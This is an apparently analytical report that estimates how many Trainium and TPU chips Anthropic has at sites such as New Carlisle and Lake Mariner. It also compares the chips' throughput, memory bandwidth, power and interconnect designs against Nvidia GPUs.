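Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the Indiana campus at around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The half a million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported there in October amounted to only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI counts each chip as a little over 0.6 of an H100. Four more buildings had opened by late December, bringing the campus to 471,000 H100-equivalents, or some 700,000 to 800,000 chips. If Claude was running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by then, at least 200,000 were at other Amazon sites.

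The figures are harder to reconcile after that. By the same conversion, New Carlisle would have held 1.0 to 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in March 2026, about three-quarters of the 1.4 million Amazon had disclosed in February. That is possible, but it would leave few for Amazon's other sites and customers. Epoch AI may have dated some buildings too early, or Amazon may have kept installing Trainium2 after it gave its total.

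### Trainium3

There is no public count of the Trainium3 chips Anthropic uses. In the April 2026 agreement, Amazon promised nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year. Since the agreement, New Carlisle has gained only Buildings 17 and 18, with 127 megawatts of IT power, so most of the promised capacity must be either at other Amazon sites or late.

Buildings 17 and 18 may contain Trainium3. Epoch AI's summary of the campus mentions only Trainium2, but it estimates about 38 per cent more compute per megawatt for these two buildings than for the first 16. That nearly matches its figure for Buildings 19–32, where it explicitly assumes Trainium3. If Amazon filled Buildings 17 and 18 with Trainium2, the campus would have about 780,000 H100-equivalents.

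Andy Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was adding an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.25 million a year, but the figure doesn't separate Trainium3 from other chips, or Anthropic from Amazon's other customers.

### TPUs in Google's own data centres

Google and Anthropic have not disclosed how many of the "up to one million" TPUs are running. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, Google is supplying them from across its own network of data centres rather than from a single campus.

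Satellite images can show that Google has opened a new building, and analysts can guess from the date which chips are inside. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, Epoch AI would assume a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. But Google also uses TPUs for its own models and rents them to other customers, possibly in the same building, so outsiders can't check whether the gigawatt that Anthropic expected in 2026 has arrived.

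### The Fluidstack sites

The TPUs that Anthropic leases for itself are easier to track. They are going into buildings that Fluidstack rents at five sites, and several of the developers are public companies that report their progress to shareholders. The announcements don't make clear whether these TPUs are part of the million or in addition to it.

When Anthropic announced the Fluidstack programme in November 2025, it said the sites would start coming online throughout 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). A year later, only Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, had a confirmed opening. The capacities below come from Epoch AI.

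| Site | Developer | Critical IT load | Expected opening | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | In stages, May 2026 to March 2027 | One building in use, half of the second switched on |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | In stages to the end of 2026 | Halls still due in November 2026 |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | Second half of 2026 | No confirmed opening |
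| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | First hall in second quarter of 2027 | Under construction |
| Meridian Arc, probably Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | Unknown | Probably in permitting in May 2026 |

Lake Mariner is a former coal plant on the shore of Lake Ontario, where TeraWulf is putting up three buildings for Anthropic. The first, CB3, has 42 megawatts of IT power, and CB4 and CB5 will have 168 each. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* dates the opening of CB3 to the end of May 2026, partly because a drone video from 8 May shows several cooling units running. Fluidstack's lease on CB3 began on 13 July, according to Griffin's *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026).

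The other two buildings are late. In February, TeraWulf expected to power up CB4 by the third quarter of 2026 and CB5 by the fourth. By early November, Fluidstack's equipment was running in only two of CB4's four halls, with the others due before the end of the year. TeraWulf now expects CB5 by the end of March 2027. In August, Epoch AI had predicted this three-month delay to CB5 based on the pace of CB4 and similar projects.

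Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 Ironwood TPUs at Lake Mariner from 31 October, but that includes all of CB4. TeraWulf's account supports about 75,000, with 25,000 in CB3 and 50,000 in the two CB4 halls that had power but had not yet started commercial operation. These numbers come from dividing the available power by the power each chip needs, since nobody has published a direct count. They are the best available evidence of how many TPUs Anthropic has running at an identifiable site.

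Cipher, the former Bitcoin miner developing Barber Lake, reported on 2 November that data halls there would come online through the end of the year, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Cipher also reported its first rent from AI computing, but that rent came from Black Pearl, which is not one of the five Fluidstack sites for Anthropic.

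The dates for Abernathy and River Bend come from Lockwood, whose website catalogues AI data centres. Lockwood considers Anthropic's connection to Abernathy speculative, but Epoch AI includes the site among the five. Anthropic's role at River Bend is public. Hut 8 is to provide at least 245 megawatts there, and possibly more than 1,000, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*.

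Meridian Arc is the largest of the five and probably the furthest from opening. It appears to be the 430-megawatt campus in New Lebanon, Indiana, since the partners and capacity are the same. Data Center Observer's *Fluidstack* lists that campus as still in permitting.

If Fluidstack filled all 1,428 megawatts at Lake Mariner's density, the five sites would hold about 850,000 Ironwood chips. In early November, about 126 megawatts at Lake Mariner had power, 9 per cent of the five-site total. The lenders expect to have paid out about 70 per cent of the money for the first batch of leased TPUs by summer 2027. The whole batch needs somewhat more than a gigawatt, so racks needing roughly 700 to 750 megawatts should have arrived by then. Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy will have room for 753 megawatts when finished. That leaves little to spare until River Bend opens, so further delays to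 the buildings could hold up the chips.

Ironwood is the newest TPU that Epoch AI has identified at a site for Anthropic. The next generation is due to start arriving in 2027 under the agreement with Google and Broadcom. Anthropic has also directly leased a TeraWulf campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. Griffin reports that foundation work has begun and that TeraWulf plans to deliver the site in phases between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028.

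### Unseen chips and unknown users

An image can show that a building is ready for chips, but it rarely shows how many chips the building contains. CB4, for example, was mostly complete in July, but half its halls had yet to start in November. Estimates based on a building's full capacity will usually be too high in the months after it opens.

Even chips that are certainly running may belong to a company other than Anthropic. TeraWulf reported that 102 megawatts of capacity at Lake Mariner were earning rent in the third quarter, but CB3 accounts for only 42 of them. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists both Nvidia chips and TPUs on the campus, and names G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as a second user. Attributing all 102 megawatts to Anthropic would more than double its true share.

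Many sites are also missing from public databases. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) tried to map all the capacity that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026, about 15 gigawatts across all makes of chip. It could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites, many of which are not yet built.

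## The throughput and memory of a single chip

Google's Ironwood TPU is rated for about three and a half times as many arithmetic operations per second as Amazon's Trainium2 chip. The half a million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported in Indiana in October 2025 therefore had about the same peak throughput as 140,000 Ironwoods. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, which matters because serving models and reinforcement learning often depend more on memory than on arithmetic.

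| Chip | BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 GiB | 2.9 TB/s | About 500 W (estimate) | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 GiB | 4.9 TB/s | – | December 2025 |
| Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 GiB | 7.4 TB/s | About 1,000 W (estimate) | November 2025 |
| TPU 8t | – | About 6,300 (estimate) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | Not yet in November 2026 |
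| TPU 8i | – | – | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | – | Not yet in November 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W | Late 2022 |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W | Early 2025 |
| Nvidia GB300 (one GPU) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | Second half of 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin (one GPU) | – | About 17,500 (estimate) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | – | Planned for second half of 2026 |

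AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* and *Trainium3 Architecture* give the throughput and memory figures for Amazon's chips, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives those for Ironwood. Tom's Hardware lists the same throughput for Nvidia's two Blackwell GPUs.

Google and Nvidia promote their newest chips by their speed in FP4, a 4-bit format. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 12,600 trillion operations per second for TPU 8t, designed for training, and 10,100 trillion for TPU 8i, designed for serving. It also says that FP4 doubles the speed of TPU 8t's matrix units, so the chip's FP8 peak should be about half its FP4 peak. Tom's Hardware puts Rubin at 35,000 trillion in FP4 for training, and the table's estimate for Rubin assumes the same doubling. Halving the FP8 speed would not reliably give the BF16 speed, because the ratio between 16-bit and 8-bit speeds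 is no longer fixed. Trainium3, for example, is almost four times as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

The power figures are less reliable than the others. Nvidia publishes maximum ratings for its GPUs, but the Trainium2 figure is an estimate from *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024). Analysts at xpu.pub inferred Ironwood's figure from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts.

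The dates for Amazon's and Google's chips are when cloud customers could first rent them, which may differ from when deliveries reached large volumes. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives 2 December 2025 as the date Trainium3 became generally available. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) reported in November that Ironwood would be generally available "in the coming weeks". A year later, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both eighth-generation chips as "coming soon".

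### Chips, packages and dies

Each row describes one package, which is what vendors usually count as a chip or a GPU. The H100 package has one compute die (a single piece of silicon), while Trainium2, Trainium3, Ironwood and Nvidia's later GPUs have two. Software may count differently. JAX, Google's machine-learning library, presents every Ironwood chip as two devices, each with half the chip's memory, so a job on 1,000 devices uses 500 chips.

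Product names cause similar confusion, since a GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs. Patel and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that 400,000 Trainium2 chips have less raw throughput than 100,000 GB200s. That is true by the vendors' figures only if they meant 100,000 modules. The Trainium2 cluster would have about 7 per cent more BF16 throughput than 100,000 single GPUs. Google's TPU 8i Max raises the same problem because it puts two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*.

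Amazon also advertises sparse speeds, but its published figures differ. The architecture page lists a sparse peak for Trainium2 of 2,563 trillion operations per second in every format that supports sparsity, but AWS gave 5,200 trillion when it launched the chip. Both sources list a dense FP8 peak of about 1,300 trillion.

### Systolic arrays and GPU cores

Trainium chips and TPUs do most of their arithmetic in a few large grids of multipliers called systolic arrays. In a typical design, the chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per cell, and feeds in the inputs from one edge. On each clock cycle, every cell multiplies the input passing through it by its stored parameter, adds the result to a running total from the neighbouring cell, and passes the input and the new total on. The finished totals emerge at the far edge. The chip can use each number many times after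 reading it from memory once, which saves time and power.

Each of Trainium2's eight cores has an array of 128 by 128 cells. Ironwood's arrays are 256 by 256, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood*. An H100 spreads its matrix arithmetic over 528 much smaller units, called tensor cores, which sit among cores that programmers can use for almost any parallel computation. Patel and colleagues think that large units usually suit language models better because they need less control circuitry for the same amount of arithmetic.

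But large arrays waste capacity when a matrix doesn't fit them. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-wide array, which leaves 41 per cent of the array's columns idle on average. It needs three passes through a 128-wide array, which leaves 22 per cent idle. Developers can avoid much of this waste by choosing dimensions that are multiples of the array's width, which is easier for a company that designs its own models.

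Trainium2 has separate engines for steps other than matrix arithmetic, such as normalising a list of numbers, and 16 small cores that only manage communication with other chips. On an Nvidia GPU, communication uses some of the same cores as the arithmetic, and expert programmers have to tune the split. Patel and colleagues prefer Amazon's arrangement, but they warn that its designers had to fix the engines' relative sizes well before they knew what future models would need. If one engine is too small, the others wait for it. Gupta and Mugazambi describe changes to the vector unit in Google's TPU 8t, which handles the non-matrix steps, that let more of its work overlap with the matrix arithmetic. This suggests that earlier TPUs had the same problem.

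### H100-equivalents and operations per byte

| Chip | H100-equivalents, by FP8 | H100-equivalents, by BF16 | Operations per byte, BF16 | Operations per byte, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 230 | 448 |
| Trainium3 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 137 | 514 |
| Ironwood | 2.33 | 2.33 | 313 | 625 |
| TPU 8t | About 3.2 | – | – | About 965 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 295 | 591 |
| GB200 or GB300 (one GPU) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 313 | 625 |
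| Rubin (one GPU) | About 8.8 | – | – | About 795 |

A million Trainium2 chips amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, and a million Ironwoods to 2.3 million. Each Trainium3 chip counts as 1.27 H100s in FP8 but only 0.68 in BF16, in which it is no faster than Trainium2. The FP8 figure is for MXFP8, a format in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. A training run that uses MXFP8 for nearly all its matrix arithmetic could go almost twice as fast on Trainium3 as on the same number of Trainium2 chips, while a run in BF16 would gain only from the better memory and links.

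The last two columns divide peak throughput by memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. If a program does fewer operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

The number of operations a chip does per byte it reads depends mainly on how many tokens it processes together. A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, and a model does about two operations with it per token, so reading it once for a batch of 100 tokens gives 200 operations, or 100 per byte. The BF16 ratio in the table is therefore roughly the batch size at which arithmetic, instead of memory, starts to limit the chip. That is 230 tokens for Trainium2 and 313 for Ironwood or a GB200. An FP8 parameter takes up one byte, so the necessary batch is half the FP8 ratio, or about 224 tokens for Trainium2 and 313 for the other two.

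### Which work memory limits

Pretraining easily reaches these batch sizes because the model can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The first stage of answering a customer, when the model reads the prompt, can also reach them. In both cases, peak throughput is a reasonable guide to a chip's speed if the links and software don't slow it down.

Writing the answer is different because each new token depends on the one before. A conversation provides only one token at a time, so the batch size equals the number of conversations the chip handles at once. With a single conversation, a Trainium2 chip would use less than half a per cent of its BF16 capacity.

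Suppose a chip stores 50 billion parameters in FP8, which take up 50 gigabytes. When serving 64 conversations at once, Trainium2 needs 17 milliseconds to read the parameters and 5 to do the arithmetic for one new token in each conversation. Ironwood needs about 7 milliseconds for the reading and 1.4 for the arithmetic. Since a chip can do both at the same time, the slower task determines the total time, and Ironwood is about 2.5 times as fast. For a batch of 2,000 tokens from a prompt or a training text, the arithmetic takes Trainium2 154 milliseconds and Ironwood 43. Ironwood is then about 3.6 times as fast, which is its full advantage in rated arithmetic speed.

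Memory is still more important for mixtures of experts, a design used in many large models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If a model has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, a batch of 313 tokens gives each expert only about ten. Giving each expert 313 would take a batch of about 10,000. Patel and colleagues suggest that the spread of such models may have made Trainium2's low ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth the right choice.

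The other is the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Every conversation has its own cache, and the chip has to read it for each new token. With a larger batch, the chip can use each read of the parameters for more tokens, but it still has to read just as much cache per token. The caches also take up memory, which limits the number of conversations a chip can handle at once.

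Reinforcement learning has the same bottlenecks when a model generates attempts at a task. No customer is waiting, so the developer can run many attempts together and let each one go slowly. But attempts at hard problems can be very long, and their caches may fill the memory before the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Updating the parameters afterward resembles pretraining and depends more on throughput.

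A weaker chip can therefore be a good choice for serving and reinforcement learning. When memory is the limit, a stronger chip's extra arithmetic units are idle, although the buyer has paid for them. Four Trainium2 chips have slightly more peak throughput than one GB200 GPU, 45 per cent more memory bandwidth and twice the memory. Two Trainium3 chips match the GPU's FP8 throughput and have 22 per cent more bandwidth. A single GB200 GPU is faster than a single Trainium2 at memory-limited work because it has 2.8 times the bandwidth. Trainium2 therefore has the advantage only if four chips cost no more than the GPU and share the work efficiently.

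Google designs its chips on the same reasoning. TPU 8i has about a fifth less FP4 throughput than TPU 8t but about a third more memory and bandwidth, and Google recommends it for reinforcement learning as well as serving. Google explained that inference needs more high-bandwidth memory per unit of compute, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). TPU 8t also has less bandwidth than Ironwood, so it would probably be a poor replacement for Ironwood in work limited by memory bandwidth.

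Amazon's designers have favoured memory too. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, attribute Trainium3's 70 per cent gain in bandwidth to faster memory. Amazon kept the same number of memory stacks but replaced Samsung's, which had limited Trainium2's bandwidth, with stacks from SK Hynix and Micron. Patel, Nishball and Chu expect Trainium4 to have twice as many stacks, of a newer type, and four times Trainium3's bandwidth. That would be almost 20 terabytes per second, close to Rubin's 22.

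In 2024, SemiAnalysis expected most Trainium2 chips to be used for inference and considered the chip unproven for training. The specifications support the expectation about inference better than the doubt about training. Nothing in the specifications prevents Anthropic from training a large model on Trainium2, but it would need almost four times as many chips as with GB200 GPUs to reach the same peak throughput.

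### From gigawatts to chips

Converting a gigawatt into chips requires an estimate of the IT load per chip, and only some of the necessary figures are public.

| Chip | IT load per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | Memory bandwidth per gigawatt (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 690,000 | 690,000 | 2.3 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 2,090 W | 480,000 | 1.2 million | 3.8 |
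| GB300 (one GPU) | About 2,290 W | 440,000 | 1.1 million | 3.5 |
| Trainium2 | 750–870 W | 1.15–1.33 million | 750,000–880,000 | 3.3–3.9 |
| Trainium3 | About 1,220 W | 820,000 | 1.0 million | 4.0 |
| Ironwood | 1,085–1,680 W | 600,000–920,000 | 1.4–2.1 million | 4.4–6.8 |

H100-equivalents are calculated from FP8 throughput, and a gigawatt means a gigawatt of IT load. If a company's gigawatt figure covers the whole site, the results are too high by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

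The loads for the H100 and GB200 come from Epoch AI. The GB300 figure assumes that everything except the GPU uses as much power as in a GB200 system. For Trainium2, the low end comes from SemiAnalysis' estimate of 24 kilowatts for a rack of 32 chips, and the high end follows from Epoch AI's estimates for the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle. The figure of roughly 800 watts for the first seven buildings is between the two.

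Trainium3's load is the least certain, because it comes from Epoch AI's forecast for buildings that Amazon hasn't finished. The figure is consistent with the 40 per cent improvement in energy efficiency that Amazon claims over earlier generations. AWS has also claimed a fourfold improvement, according to Tom's Hardware, but that can't refer to peak FP8 throughput per watt. Trainium3 does less than twice as many FP8 operations per second as Trainium2, so for that it would have to use less than half as much power.

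Epoch AI assumes 1,680 watts per Ironwood chip at Lake Mariner, while Google's figure of 10 megawatts for 9,216 chips works out to 1,085 watts each. Google's figure may leave out some of the servers and networking, so the higher estimate is the safer assumption. Anthropic's deal with Google is consistent with both estimates, because a million Ironwoods would need between 1.1 and 1.7 gigawatts and Anthropic announced "well over a gigawatt."

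H100-equivalents per gigawatt also measure throughput per watt, which Nvidia improved by about three-quarters between the H100 and the GB200. The GB300 has slightly lower throughput per watt than the GB200 on this measure because Nvidia used the additional power for FP4, in which the GB300 is 50 per cent faster. Ironwood is ahead of both Blackwell systems even at the higher load. Google claims that TPU 8t has up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, but ServeTheHome reports that this depends on training with a mixture of precisions, including FP4, so it doesn't translate directly into FP8 throughput.

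Trainium2 compares better with the GB200 per watt than per chip. A gigawatt of Trainium2 has 62 to 72 per cent of the throughput of a gigawatt of GB200s, but about as much memory bandwidth. For a company that is short of power and has a lot of memory-limited work, Trainium2 is therefore much less of a handicap than the per-chip comparison suggests. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Trainium3 has about 86 per cent of the GB200's throughput per watt and slightly more bandwidth per watt.

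### Ironwood and Trainium against Blackwell

In BF16 and FP8, Ironwood roughly matches Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Trainium2 does not. Ironwood has 92 per cent of a GB200 GPU's throughput in both formats and 92 per cent of its memory bandwidth. It also has slightly more memory and probably uses less power. Trainium2 has about 27 per cent of the GB200's throughput and 36 per cent of its bandwidth. It has less throughput than the H100, which had been on the market for two years when Trainium2 arrived.

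The summary doesn't hold for FP4. Ironwood runs FP4 no faster than FP8, because Google first added native FP4 support in TPU 8t. A GB200 GPU's peak FP4 speed is 2.2 times Ironwood's, and a GB300 GPU's is 3.3 times. This gap matters most for serving, where developers can compress a finished model into fewer bits. It matters less for training as long as most large runs use 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI assumes.

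The comparison is also about to go out of date. Ironwood reached customers most of a year after the GB200, and Nvidia planned to ship Rubin in the second half of 2026. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reported in the spring that Google's eighth-generation systems should be running before the end of the year. One Rubin GPU has 2.8 times the peak FP4 throughput of a TPU 8t and 3.4 times its memory bandwidth. Google will find Rubin harder to match than Blackwell, unless Rubin needs much more power per chip or costs much more. Nothing in the specifications suggests that Trainium3 competes with Rubin chip for chip.

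Specifications don't show how much of its peak throughput a chip sustains at its power limit, or how well the software overlaps arithmetic with memory traffic. The design of the package also causes some losses. On Trainium2, a compute die reaches the memory beside the other die slightly more slowly than its own. On Ironwood, each die has a separate memory, so programs have to move data between the two explicitly. Small differences on a data sheet can therefore disappear or reverse in use. When SemiAnalysis measured Ironwood and both generations of Blackwell serving the same model in FP8, Ironwood delivered more for the money, despite its 8 per cent disadvantage in the specifications.

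## How the chips are connected

Chips working on the same model have to exchange results constantly, so a fast chip with slow links spends much of its time idle. Amazon links Trainium2 chips in groups of 64, Nvidia puts 72 GPUs on one fast network, and Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs. Half a million Trainium2 chips make about 7,800 groups, while a million Ironwoods would make about 110. The layout of the links inside a group matters as much as the group's size, because some layouts handle certain kinds of traffic badly.

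Links between chips also tend to improve more slowly than arithmetic speed. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) compares Nvidia's A100, from 2020, with its B200, from 2024. BF16 throughput grew 7.2-fold and memory bandwidth 5.1-fold, but links became only three times as fast within a server and twice as fast between servers.

### Four ways to split a model

Large models are trained on many chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes in BF16, about ten times the memory of an Ironwood or a GB200 GPU, and training needs much more for intermediate results. A run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take one chip about 27,000 years.

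In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the chips add up the gradients from all the copies, the numbers that specify how to change each parameter, so that every copy gets the same update. The gradients are a lot of data, but they have to move only once per batch, and much of the transfer can happen while the chips are still calculating.

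Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, so each chip does part of every multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results within each layer of the model before moving on to the next, which requires very fast links.

With pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. This produces little traffic, but the later groups are idle at the start of a batch and the earlier ones are idle near the end.

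Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that have its experts, and the results travel back. Any chip may need to send data to any other, a pattern called all-to-all traffic. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) reports that this traffic can take up most of a training step, even when software overlaps it with arithmetic.

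Developers usually combine these methods. They run tensor parallelism over the scale-up network, the fast links inside a group, and data parallelism over the slower scale-out network between groups, as Patel and colleagues explain. Expert parallelism also works best inside a group.

### Trainium

A Trainium2 server connects 16 chips in a 4 × 4 torus, a grid whose links wrap around at the edges so that every row and column forms a ring. Each chip has copper links to four neighbours. Four servers make up a 64-chip UltraServer, in which each chip also joins a ring with the chips in the same position in the other three servers, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture*. There are no switches, so data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to use mainly UltraServers.

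Each chip can send 128 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to each of its four neighbours in its own server and 64 GB/s to each of its two neighbours in other servers, for a total of 640 GB/s. Traffic that leaves the UltraServer goes over Amazon's Ethernet-based network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), at 25 GB/s per chip. AWS's table gives the same EFA total for one server and for a whole UltraServer. This is probably a mistake, because that total already works out to 25 GB/s per chip for one server.

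Amazon replaced the torus with switches in Trainium3, largely for mixtures of experts. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes groups of 64 or 144 chips. The 144-chip version has 36 small servers of four chips each, with one layer of switches inside the servers and another between them. Amazon advertises twice the link bandwidth of Trainium2. EFA bandwidth is still 25 GB/s per chip, although Trainium3 does almost twice as many FP8 operations per second as Trainium2.

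### TPU pods

Ironwood chips are connected in a three-dimensional torus, so each chip links directly to six others. Each rack holds 64 chips connected as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Optical fibres run from the faces of each cube to optical circuit switches, which use movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another. Google can change which cubes are connected by moving the mirrors, without recabling. A full pod of 9,216 chips has 144 cubes.

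A customer's job gets a slice of the pod, which can have any dimensions that are multiples of four. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the advantages over an earlier generation with fixed wiring. A job that needed 256 chips used to require 256 idle chips next to one another, but Google can now combine four idle cubes from anywhere in the pod. Google can also use each rack as soon as it is ready, while the older system was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips. Slices smaller than a cube don't get the wraparound links, which typically doubles communication time, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

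Each Ironwood chip can send 600 GB/s inside its pod but only 12.5 GB/s over the data-centre network outside it, a larger drop than in Amazon's or Nvidia's systems. Google's next training chip, TPU 8t, also uses a torus, which connects up to 9,600 chips with twice Ironwood's bandwidth. Gupta and Mugazambi report that TPU 8t has up to four times Ironwood's bandwidth between pods, and that a new network called Virgo can link more than 134,000 chips.

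### Nvidia racks

Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack through switches, using links called NVLink. Any GPU can send data to any other at 900 GB/s without passing it through a third GPU. Before the GB200, Nvidia connected at most eight GPUs this way.

Cable length is one reason the groups aren't larger. Passive copper is the cheapest and most reliable link, but at these speeds it reaches only about a metre, according to Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025). A torus can cover a whole hall because most of its links are short, while a switched group needs a link from every chip to the switches. Between racks, Nvidia's customers use InfiniBand or Ethernet. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists one network card per GPU, which works out to 50 GB/s for each GPU.

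| System | Chips per group | Wiring | GB/s per chip inside the group | GB/s per chip between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 64 | Torus | 640 | 25 |
| Trainium3 | 64 or 144 | Switches | About 1,100 | 25 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | Torus | 600 | 12.5 |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | Torus | 1,200 | Up to 50 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8 | Switches | 450 | 50 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 72 | Switches | 900 | 50 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | Switches | 1,800 | – |

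These figures count only the data a chip sends. Vendors usually also count the data it receives, so their figures for the links inside a group are twice as high. Google Cloud, for example, lists 1,200 GB/s for Ironwood, and Nvidia lists 3,600 GB/s for Rubin. The Trainium3 figure assumes that Amazon counts both directions, as it does for Trainium2.

### Summing gradients around a ring

Suppose N chips in a ring each have a full set of gradients, and all of them need the total. Each chip divides its gradients into N pieces. At every step, it sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 steps, each chip has the finished total for one piece, and another N − 1 steps distribute those totals to all the others. Every step moves 1/N of the data, so:

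time = 2(N − 1)/N × data ÷ bandwidth

The number of chips hardly affects the result, since 2(N − 1)/N is 1.97 for 64 chips and almost exactly 2 for 9,216. Linking each chip only to its neighbours is therefore not a disadvantage for this job. How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* points out that this holds only for large amounts of data. With small amounts, the delay of about a microsecond per hop mostly determines the total time.

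If software kept every link busy, summing 10 GB of gradients (5 billion parameters in BF16) across the chips would take 31 milliseconds on a Trainium2 UltraServer, 33 on an Ironwood cube or a full pod, and 22 on a GB200 rack. The gap between Ironwood and Nvidia may be somewhat smaller in practice. The textbook reports about 95 per cent of the rated bandwidth, measured on an older TPU in a similar operation, while *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) gives about 370 GB/s for Nvidia links rated at 450, or about 82 per cent.

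The ranking changes when one copy of the model fills the group, as often happens in large runs. Each chip in a copy then holds different parameters and must sum its gradients with those of the matching chips in other copies. Suppose there are 24 copies and each chip again has 10 GB of gradients. Each copy fills a Trainium2 UltraServer or a GB200 rack, so on those systems the gradients must cross the scale-out network. On Ironwood, the copies can be 8 × 8 layers of an 8 × 8 × 24 slice, and the gradients travel along the third dimension at 200 GB/s.

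| System | Bandwidth used | Time to sum 10 GB across 24 copies | Tokens per copy needed to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 25 GB/s | 767 ms | 10,200 |
| Ironwood | 200 GB/s | 96 ms | 4,400 |
| GB200 | 50 GB/s | 383 ms | 19,200 |

Here the TPU pod is four times as fast as Nvidia's racks and eight times as fast as Trainium2. But the delay matters only if it leaves the chips idle. Computing the gradients takes about four operations per parameter for each token, so a large enough batch keeps the chips busy while the gradients are summed. The last column gives the smallest such batch at 40 per cent utilisation in BF16. Trainium2 needs fewer tokens than the GB200 despite its slower network, because its arithmetic is slower by an even larger factor.

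With only 24 copies, all three systems need fewer than half a million tokens per update, but this requirement grows with the number of copies. If each UltraServer in a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips had its own copy, the 6,250 copies would need about 67 million tokens per update to hide the sum. Spreading each copy over ten UltraServers with pipeline parallelism would reduce that to about 6.7 million. Patel and colleagues expected sums over EFA to be difficult at this scale and thought Anthropic would need major advances in asynchronous training, in which copies don't all wait for one another's gradients.

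### Sending tokens to experts

All-to-all traffic is much harder on a torus. A cut through the middle of a torus of k × k × k chips crosses k² rings, each in two places, so 2k² links connect the two halves. All k³ chips share these links, which gives 2/k links per chip. Doubling the length of each side therefore halves the bandwidth per chip across the middle.

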